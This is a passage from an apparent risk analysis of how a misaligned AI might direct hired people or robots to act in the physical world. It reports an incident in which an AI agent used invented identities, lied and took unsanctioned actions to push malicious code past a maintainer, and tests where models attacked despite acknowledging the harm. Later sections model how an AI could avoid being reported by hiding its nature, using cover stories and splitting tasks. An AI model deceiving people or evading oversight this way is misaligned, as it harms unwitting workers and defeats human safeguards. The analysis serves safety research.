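3. Nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things.

AI would use people before robots because directing people requires only better thinking, which AI can supply without any advance in robotics. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI can watch and advise each person as they work. The AI would also redesign how whole factories run and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects.

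They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

- Individual workers become twice as productive. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become three times as productive, because AI brings ordinary firms up to the standard of the best.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as AI takes over office work and the people who did it move to physical jobs.

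The product is 12, which they round to 10.

This estimate is generous even for a whole economy. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. The estimate applies even less to a misaligned AI that hires people quietly, because such an AI would not control the world's firms or benefit from millions of office workers changing jobs. It might get the doubling in individual productivity, and perhaps some of the gain from better organisation.

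The gain from directing people also happens only once, whereas robots that build robots can keep multiplying. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of this growth in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and they think good AI management could cut this to a year or less.

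The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. If it cost $100,000 and did the work of six people earning $40,000 each, by working day and night and twice as productively, it would earn back its cost in five months. But factories currently take one to two years to build, and building them much faster would be expensive. Allowing for this and for cheaper design work by AI again gives an estimate of about a year.

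The note isn't quite consistent, since it concludes elsewhere that early doublings would probably take "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This is only a partly independent check, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the factory-based method. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss growth later speeding up to doublings every week, and the limits that natural resources might impose.

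All these estimates assume robots that can do every physical job in the chain, including making and repairing one another. No such robots exist yet, so the argument is better evidence about the order of events than about when they will happen.

### Supervision, training, travel and materials

Davidson and Hadshar concede that human adaptability and regulation would limit how fast AI-directed labour could spread. Some practical limits would also affect an AI with a much smaller workforce.

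An AI could supervise hired people closely by assigning a copy of itself to every worker, whereas a human foreman might oversee ten. This would require the copies to share what they learn and retain it from week to week, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy with only a handful of staff. Real-time advice also requires workers who will wear a camera all day. An employer can insist on that, but a stranger paying $25 for an errand may find it harder.

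AI advice can replace only some training. An AI can tell somebody through an earpiece which valve to turn next, but it can't give them a welder's manual skill. Davidson and Hadshar's factor of two assumes that the gap between average and excellent workers comes mostly from things an AI could tell people, which is plausible for assembling furniture but much less so for surgery. For skilled work, the AI would have to find people who already have the skill. They are a small fraction of the 408 million who want work, and many of them are busy.

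People can usually get to a site sooner than robots can. An AI can't shorten a drive by being more intelligent, but if it has many applicants, it can pick one who lives nearby. Somebody has to ship a robot to the site and set it up, unless a suitable one is already in the area.

Missing materials and slow reactions delay people and robots alike. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 called for were unavailable and the reactions took 20 hours, and neither depended on whether a person or a robot did the pipetting. Delays like these reduce the benefit of faster physical work. Suppose one round of a project takes 30 days, with three days of physical work and 27 days of waiting for deliveries and reactions. Robots that work ten times as fast as people would shorten the round to 27.3 days, a saving of 9%.

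### Who is faster at what?

People are faster than robots today for one-off jobs in ordinary places, such as collecting a parcel, replacing a part in an unfamiliar building or talking to a receptionist. No robot is available for most of these jobs. People are also faster for large numbers of simple jobs spread over many places, where daily output matters most, if the AI can hire enough people.

Robots are faster where an automated line for the job already exists, as in a car factory or Ginkgo's laboratory. They would also be much faster for a long chain of short steps, if one machine could do all of them. But building a new line takes so long that people with hand tools might finish first if the plan needs only a few hundred items.

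Robots would have to become enormously more numerous to overtake people at physical work in general. If each did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar suppose, matching the whole workforce would take about 630 million robots, a little over nine doublings from one million. If the number doubled every year, this would take until the late 2030s or so, assuming the first million capable robots arrived around 2030. If each doubling took six years, as the most recent one did, it would take more than half a century. Bank of America and Smart Analytics Global forecast that annual humanoid shipments will double every 13 to 16 months until 2030, which is close to the faster rate. But these are forecasts of sales, which can include robots that aren't capable enough to count towards the million.

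A misaligned AI would not have to wait that long, because it would need only enough robots for its own plan. In the crate example, fewer than six times as many robots cancelled the advantage of 1,000 people. For everyday errands, hired people would become slower, even for a single job, once a stranger could rent a capable robot online in most towns, much as people now rent cars. Such a robot would have almost no start-up delay.

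## How often do people get an AI's instructions wrong?

Nobody has measured a general error rate for people working under an AI's instructions. In individual trials, success ranged from one in twenty beginners finishing a difficult laboratory project to nurses recording usable heart scans of almost every patient. Success depends partly on how much manual skill the task needs, whether the AI can watch, and whether its instructions are correct.

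### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi in the 1950s. Someone who can knead dough or ride a bicycle usually can't explain it well enough for a beginner to get it right the first time.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentoring, because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on knowing how things should look and feel. If so, an AI that sends messages to strangers would struggle to get skilled work from them, however much it had read. It would have much less trouble with errands such as collecting a parcel.

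AI may be able to put some of this knowledge into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors responded to students' mistakes using guidelines that language models had drawn from experts' practice. But tutors already work in words, so the experiment provides little evidence about welding or pipetting.

### The trial with 153 beginners

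*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

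Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had objectives but no protocols, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that represented the work of making a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a relatively safe virus that cannot replicate by itself.

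Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

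Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for predictions beforehand (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without, according to Hong and colleagues. One reason to expect AI to help was that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

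So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI access multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it, though they put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

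### Wrong hands or wrong advice?

A later analysis of the AI group's records found a cause for the low success rates other than tacit knowledge. The participants' own ratings do fit the tacit knowledge explanation, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and videos can show movements that text cannot.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the DNA task, which began with choosing the right parts from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials counted as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several parts and then used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded.

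Among the people who got as far as requesting materials, 48 failed, 31 with a wrong plan and 17 with a workable one. The people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work, so their 41% success rate probably overstates how well the others would have done with a workable plan. Still, the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice in the conversation transcripts, so many participants may have failed because they followed their instructions correctly.

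The trial is a poor guide to 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. These improvements should help with planning, but nobody has published a comparable trial with beginners using the newer models.

Better advice may still not be good enough for open-ended work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, which suggests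 that their weakness in choosing experiments may not last.

The trial also leaves out experts, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question when a beginner might not. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because recruiting them and defining success at novel research will be harder.

Participants in the AI group also decided for themselves what to ask, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. An AI directing hired people could instead require a photograph after every step and correct the worker before the next one. But it would have to arrange a laboratory and supplies, which the participants already had. The trial could therefore overstate or understate what such an AI could achieve.

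### What if the AI can watch?

Heart ultrasound is the best-tested example of AI guiding people's hands as they work. The operator must position and angle a probe so the heart appears clearly, which normally takes a lot of practice. Guidance software analyzes the live image and gives the operator instructions for moving the probe.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The nurses did far better than the beginners in the virus trial, but they already knew how to handle patients, and the experts judged whether the images were usable for a few simple questions, not whether patients got the right diagnosis.

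Another trial shows that results can depend heavily on letting the software decide when the work is good enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 99.7% of the clips that the software recorded automatically were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of those that novices chose to record manually. The comparison is probably unfair to the novices, who would have needed manual recording mostly when the software couldn't find a good view.

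Results vary with the set-up. A randomised trial, *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, found that AI-guided novices worked faster and got better images than novices with standard devices. But Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, tested 14 novices and 10 doctors with more experience on a single view of the heart, and found that AI improved image quality only for the experienced group. This was a small study of immediate effects, so it does not overturn the others, but it suggests that beginners may need some skill before the prompts help them.

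There is less evidence from wearable cameras. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) reports that a novice guided by a headset system matched an expert on one process in a single session. The system monitors people making microscopic structures in a cleanroom. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a similar system, LabOS, which compares live video with a written protocol and flags lapses in technique. Despite the headline, researchers at Stanford and Princeton were still running early pilot tests of LabOS.

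Cameras bring problems of their own. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports that when remote physicians guided ambulance crews through smart glasses, communication broke down less often than over the radio, but the calls took longer than by phone. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists noise, gloves, dust, blocked views and dropped connections among the things developers must test for in industry. It also notes that spotting an error isn't enough if the help arrives after the error has spread to later steps.

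### The arithmetic of errors

Small error rates can ruin long jobs. Suppose that a job has k steps, that all of them must go right, and that each succeeds with probability q regardless of the others. The whole job then succeeds with probability qᵏ:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

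A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time will usually complete a five-step errand, but will fail a 20-step job nearly two-thirds of the time.

An AI can have several people each do the whole job. If n people make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − qᵏ)ⁿ. Five attempts at the 20-step job raise the chance from 36% to 89%. The AI must also be able to tell which attempt worked, or it may use a failed one.

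The five workers' attempts are not independent if they all receive the same wrong instruction, because then they will all fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI's plan contains a fatal mistake. Five attempts then succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.89, or 62%, and even a thousand attempts would not raise that above 70%.

IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report, describes nearly the same problem at a robotic chemistry laboratory run by the company Molecule.one, working with Google. An AI planned 384 experiments to find a new reaction, but nearly all of them used two starting materials that reacted badly with each other, which neither the AI nor the human researchers had foreseen. One experiment without that pair succeeded. After human chemists found the cause, the next round worked in 37 of 96 attempts. An AI directing hired workers could reduce the risk of shared mistakes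 by giving them different plans, but somebody would still have to work out why the first plans had failed.

Repetition also helps less when failures are visible. A botched job may start a fire, break someone's equipment or prompt a complaint. Suppose workers try one after another and one failure in five exposes the whole plan. The chance that one of five attempts succeeds before exposure is then 71%, compared with 89% if failures never expose the plan. Unlimited attempts would raise the 71% only to 74%. Each added worker also brings some risk of exposure, whether or not the work fails.

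But the formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because people differ in ability. Active Site explains that the chance of finishing all three core tasks in the virus trial is the product of the chances for each task. Multiplying the success rates in the first table gives about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. One reason is that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Leaving out the cell task still gives only about 3% and 2%, so the same people probably tended to do well at both of the other tasks. Only nine people finished all three tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an AI would do better to find and keep one capable worker than to hire a new person for each step.

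### Experts, checks and finished services

Hiring experts is the most obvious way to reduce errors. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing the 20-step job from 36% to 82%, almost as much as making five attempts at 95% would. Experts can also correct bad instructions, which would otherwise cause the same mistake in every attempt. But experts are harder to find, and one who knows enough to correct the work may also realize what it is for.

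Checking each step is even more effective, if the checks are reliable. Suppose a photograph or sensor reveals every error at once and the worker can redo a failed step once. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and the 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time. This takes 21 steps on average, compared with up to 100 for five complete attempts. If the check catches only four errors in five, the job's success rate drops to 79%, still more than double the original chance.

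How well an AI could check people's work depends on the kind of work. Ultrasound is unusually well suited to checking because the image is the product. A finished weld may look fine in a photograph even though the joint is weak, and by then it may be impossible to redo the step. Laboratory work often produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks to test how well agents read raw results. An AI may also fail to pay consistent attention. Luna had cameras in its shop and still missed most of an employee's late arrivals.

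The third option is to buy a finished product or service. A single order from a company with trained staff and proper equipment can replace many risky steps. If one purchase that works 99% of the time replaces 17 of the 20 steps, and hired people get each of the other three right 95% of the time, the chance of success rises to about 85%. For ordinary goods, this is so much easier than hiring strangers that an AI would have little reason to do anything else. It works less well for anything unusual, because the AI has to specify exactly what it wants and can make mistakes in doing so. Companies that sell sensitive goods may also check who is buying.

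### Do robots make fewer mistakes?

Robots are much more consistent than people at work they are set up to do. A machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish the 20-step job 98% of the time.

That reliability doesn't extend to unfamiliar work. *LabEvolver* (2026), which presents an AI agent for laboratory robots, reports that the agent relies on skills and safety rules designed by people, which may limit how it adapts to new operations and new kinds of failure. Knowledge of the field doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a study of agents operating a high-powered microscope, in which agents that answered questions about the field well did not reliably operate the instrument well.

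Published success rates for robots need as much caution as those for people. IT之家 repeats a well-known 2023 result in which an automated laboratory in Berkeley made 36 of 57 requested materials. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the laboratory's researchers issued a correction in January 2026 revising their claims about what they had made and how new it was.

Robots are also more likely than people to all make the same mistake, since identical machines carry out a bad instruction in the same way. A person might notice that two liquids are fizzing when they shouldn't, or that a part doesn't fit, and stop to ask. But a worker can catch such errors only if they know roughly what the result should look like, and an unwitting worker may not.

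An AI that had to use people instead of robots would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage in long, delicate and repetitive work that existing machines can do well. For a short job in an unfamiliar building, an ordinary person with a phone would probably make fewer mistakes than any robot now available.

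## Do people refuse or report suspicious requests?

A person who could do a job well may still be unwilling to do it. When a request looks suspicious, people can comply, ignore it, refuse, or report it.

If someone ignores or refuses a misaligned AI's request, the AI loses a little time and tries the next candidate, who doesn't know that anyone has turned the job down. Refusing without reporting stops the plan only if the AI needs that particular person, such as the one employee who can open a certain door. Reporting is the only response that reliably does more damage, because an employer, a website or the police can then warn other people and start looking for whoever made the request.

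People can also accept a job and report it, which is worse for the AI than a refusal because the AI carries on with its plan while the police watch.

### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent pressed a stranger to approve malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The main account is *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. However, most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

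That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Willison (2026), the technical report suggests that the agent mistakenly thought the project was connected to the challenge. The agent needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the software. It researched the maintainers and used invented identities to press for approval, but the maintainer refused.

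The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story. Demir was looking for open-source projects to improve his CV after more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. He spotted the malicious code and posted a public warning. The agent denied everything, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, supported the denial. Demir told Reuters that this made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. After checking with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, he stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

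Demir's report stopped the code but didn't expose the agent. He thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him. AISI had found out separately, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It also took some luck for a suspicious student with spare time to be there. AISI judges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

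The institute also warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so these were not the versions available to the public. In some runs, a configuration mistake led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it can't say how far they understood that their targets were real.

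Outside experts disagree about how to interpret the agent's behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", while Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, wants people to take the behaviour extremely seriously. Demir's and the maintainer's behaviour is easier to interpret, because neither knew they were part of a test.

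AISI planned an independent review by METR. That review was still to come when AISI published its own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which mentions that the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR.

The follow-up tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. The researchers recreated the moment before it submitted the code in a simulation and edited its notes to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 went ahead every time, although when asked separately, it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm. The exception,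 Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. If Mythos 5 behaved the same way in the real incident, any refusal would have had to come from a person.

### Milgram's experiments

The maintainer had no obligation to the agent. People may find it harder to refuse somebody who seems to have authority over them, as Stanley Milgram found at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He asked each volunteer to act as a "teacher" and give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on.

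In the best-known version, 62.5% went all the way to 450 volts, which was 500 times the share that psychiatrists predicted after reading the plan. But Milgram ran many versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. The differences between versions are more informative than the average:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
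|---|---|---|
| Somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Best-known version | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, with recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, with only a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

An AI that hires people online is in much the same position as Milgram's absent experimenter, whom only 24 of 80 people obeyed. However, it could give people jobs that contribute only indirectly to the harm, and nearly everyone went along when another person pressed the switch. Milgram never combined an absent experimenter with an indirect role, so we can't tell from his results which effect would be stronger.

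The experimenter also had the authority of a university and a scientific purpose. Haslam and colleagues found that people obeyed less when someone who appeared to be another volunteer took over his role. A stranger offering $25 on a website has even less authority than that volunteer.

Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed, and the explanations have different implications for hired work. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists three. One is a social norm against openly defying authority, which should matter much less when a worker can stop answering messages. Another is surprise, since the volunteers expected a memory test and found themselves in an entirely different role. The third is a tendency to carry on with something already started, which could apply to a worker whose jobs start out innocent and gradually get worse.

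Milgram's volunteers also kept their small fee whatever they did, while a hired worker usually gets paid only for finished work. A worker who thinks about quitting therefore has more money to lose, but would probably feel less embarrassed. Haslam and colleagues also mention archival research that found troubling differences between how Milgram described his procedure and what happened in the laboratory.

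Later experiments have still found high obedience. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 participants (87.5%) pressed all ten buttons, each for a stronger shock than the last. Half had been led to expect that they would swap places with the learner, but this made no significant difference. Ten buttons is far fewer than Milgram's 30 switches, so this rate isn't directly comparable with his 62.5%.

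### Orders from machines

It isn't clear whether people obey machines as readily as they obey other people. In *Obedience to Robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated the ten-button experiment with a humanoid robot giving the instructions. Ninety percent of participants pressed every button, the same share as with a human experimenter. But each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

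The result was different when the work was boring. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had people rename computer files for up to 80 minutes while an experimenter urged them on. When the experimenter was human, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% when it was a small robot. This was also a small study, and nobody thinks renaming files is wrong, so it tests whether people will put up with tedium more than whether they will refuse to do something wrong. It is still relevant because hired work is more often tedious than shocking.

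Research on AI supervisors comes closer to paid work. In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) consistently found that participants followed unethical instructions less from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seems to be partly because people see less of a mind in an AI supervisor. Advice may work differently from orders. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging people to lie for money increased lying equally whether a person or an AI had written it, even when participants knew which.

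An AI that wanted people to obey it would therefore have some reason to pass as human. This may not be difficult, since Demir thought the agent was a person precisely because it was lying to him.

### Who will cheat for pay?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and AI models respond to dishonest instructions. They used a standard test of cheating in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns one cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, somebody who always reports a 6 earns 60 cents, compared with an average of 35 cents for honest reports.

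In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for somebody else to do the reporting. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to AI models, and paid the people more if they followed them. Nearly everyone obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half the people refused, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied.

About half of the participants refused, which is encouraging, but the rest were willing to lie for a stranger for very little money. The cheating had no obvious victim and carried no risk of prison, so fewer people would presumably agree to something more serious. But a larger payment might have persuaded more participants to cheat. The instructions came from people rather than an AI. The researchers measured only whether participants cheated, so the experiment doesn't provide a reporting rate.

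The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old. Explicit prohibitions reduced their cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. This result and AISI's follow-up are evidence that a person is more likely than a machine to refuse a bad order.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they instead set a dial for a machine somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. These participants were giving orders, whereas hired workers take them, but the result suggests that many people who would refuse to lie themselves will let a machine do it for them. A worker who can avoid thinking about what a job is for may likewise accept work they would otherwise refuse.

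### Two bribes

In the summer of 2020, a Russian man named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory a bribe to put malicious software on the company's network. According to the US Justice Department's complaint, the offer reached $1 million. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee then recorded further conversations with Kriuchkov for investigators. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in August, and he later pleaded guilty.

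In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed a small group of its overseas customer-support workers to copy customer data, in a breach that affected 69,461 people. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet, but Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest. The company had already dismissed some of the workers after catching them looking up data they didn't need. By its account, it found them through monitoring rather than through colleagues reporting a bribe.

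Kriuchkov's million-dollar offer failed, while presumably much smaller bribes to the support workers succeeded, so the size of the offer can't be the whole explanation. Kriuchkov wanted one employee to do something drastic that was plainly a crime. The support workers already looked up customer records all day, and the criminals paid them to copy what was on the screen. The criminals also needed only a few of the many support workers, and dozens may have turned them down without telling anyone.

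We can't tell from these cases how often people accept bribes, because those who quietly decline rarely make the news, and neither do those who accept and get away with it. According to the Tesla complaint, Kriuchkov claimed that an insider recruited years earlier still worked at the company he had betrayed. This may have been a boast to help his pitch, but if it was true, that insider would be missing from any list of known cases. Foreign intelligence services have also organised sabotage through strangers online, which is further evidence that some people accept even dangerous work.

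### How often do people report?

There is no good measurement of how often people report suspicious job offers. The nearest substitute comes from phishing exercises, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails and record who clicks the link and who alerts the security team. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 20% of recipients reported the fake email. Of those who clicked, 11% also reported it, which suggests that some people who comply with a suspicious request will still report it. The 2025 edition gives a base reporting rate of 5%, and 21% among people with recent training.

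These figures probably overestimate how often a stranger looking for work would report a suspicious request. An office worker has usually been told what phishing looks like, can often report it with one click, and loses nothing by doing so. A freelancer who reports a client loses the fee and may not know whom to tell. But a request to commit a serious crime is more alarming than a phishing email about a parcel, and the Tesla employee recognised one without needing training.

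Reports also help only if someone acts on them. Demir posted his on the project's own page, where the person who could block the code was bound to see it. RentAHuman didn't even remove the post asking for 100 new accounts, so a worker who complained about a job there might have received no answer.

### How many approaches can stay secret?

Even a low reporting rate can expose an AI that has to approach many people. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the people it approaches comply and a fraction *r* report it. Finding *m* workers then takes about *m*/*c* approaches. If everyone decides independently, the chance that nobody reports is

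(1 − *r*)^(*m*/*c*)

Take an AI that needs five workers, and assume that 10% of people comply and 2% report. It has to approach about 50 people, and the chance of no report is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. All three inputs are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. For five workers, the chances of no report are:

| | 0.1% report | 2% report | 5% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% comply (10 approaches) | 99% | 82% | 60% |
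| 10% comply (50 approaches) | 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% comply (500 approaches) | 61% | 0.004% | practically none |

The top row might describe petty dishonesty of the kind Köbis and colleagues studied, and the bottom row a serious crime that almost everyone would refuse to commit. An AI could hire people for petty dishonesty with little risk unless they are fairly quick to report the request. Hiring for a serious crime would carry little risk only if almost nobody reported it.

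When *r* is small, the formula is close to *e*^(−*mr*/*c*), where *mr*/*c* is the expected number of reports, so the ratio of people who comply to people who report matters more than either rate alone. An AI that needs five workers has an even chance of avoiding any report if about seven people comply for each one who reports. If it needs only one worker, a ratio of less than two to one is enough.

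The formula is slightly crude because it fixes the number of approaches in advance. If the AI approaches people one at a time and stops at the fifth acceptance, its chance of avoiding a report is (*c*/(*c* + *r*))^*m*, or 40% in the example. This could be very slow. Contacting all 50 at once would be faster, but the AI would have only a 57% chance of finding at least five workers. It also couldn't withdraw the remaining messages once five people accepted, so the other recipients could still report it.

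Some people will also accept the job and report it later. If each of the five workers has an 11% chance of doing so, the rate at which people reported fake phishing emails after clicking on them, the chance of no report falls from 36% to 20%. But if only one early report in ten leads anyone to act, the effective reporting rate drops to 0.2%, and the chance that the 50 approaches prompt no action rises to 90%. Getting websites or police to follow up reports could therefore help as much as getting the public to make more of them.

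People's decisions also aren't really independent. Fifty employees of one company may talk to one another, and a single report can make all of them suspicious, whereas 50 freelancers in different countries will probably never meet. An AI that is reported could try again under another name. The agent in AISI's test considered doing this when people challenged its code. And the example assumes that people can tell something is wrong, so an AI that hid the purpose of the work could raise *c* and lower *r*.

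## Can deception and task splitting prevent refusal?

The people who refused in Milgram's laboratory and in the die-rolling experiment could see what somebody was asking them to do. An AI could try to hide this. The argument that hiding it would prevent refusals has four steps:

1. People refuse a job as wrong only if they suspect that something is wrong with it.
2. They become suspicious only if they have information that points that way.
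3. Whoever assigns the job controls much of that information.
4. So whoever assigns the job can prevent many refusals by withholding information or making it up.

An AI can withhold information from the people it hires by splitting up a task, or give them false information through a cover story. It can also leave out that it is an AI, as Luna did with applicants who didn't ask.

In the earlier example of an AI that needed five workers, if a disguise raised compliance from 10% to 50% and cut reporting from 2% to 0.1%, the chance that nobody reports the AI would rise from 36% to 99%.

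The third step is the weakest, because a worker also learns from the place, the materials and the job itself, which the AI can't fully control. The second step has a gap too, because secrecy can itself make people suspicious. If someone offers a stranger far too much money for a simple errand and won't explain why, the stranger may refuse even without learning anything about the plan.

### Splitting up a surprise party

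Suppose Maya is planning a surprise party for Tom. She asks one friend to take Tom to the cinema, orders a cake from a baker, borrows 30 chairs from a neighbour and books the room above a restaurant. Each request makes sense by itself, and none of the four people needs to know about the other requests.

The disguise isn't perfect. The baker has to write "Happy 40th, Tom" on the cake, and the restaurant's staff can work out nearly everything from the cake, the chairs and the guests arriving. If the film is cancelled, the friend may take Tom to the same restaurant for dinner, because nobody told the friend to avoid it.

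Splitting the work also involves more people. Suppose one person doing the whole job would have a 50% chance of becoming suspicious. If ten people share it and each has an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one becomes suspicious is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. With 25 people it is 53%, slightly higher than with one person doing everything. Splitting therefore helps only if each piece reveals much less than the whole job would.

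### Who would be guilty?

Krook explains that a conviction usually requires both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. English law excuses innocent agents, such as the wife who passed on the poisoned apple, because they supply only the act. A mistaken belief that the job is lawful can also protect a worker. Similarly, a court can convict someone of aiding an offence only if they knew its essential facts.

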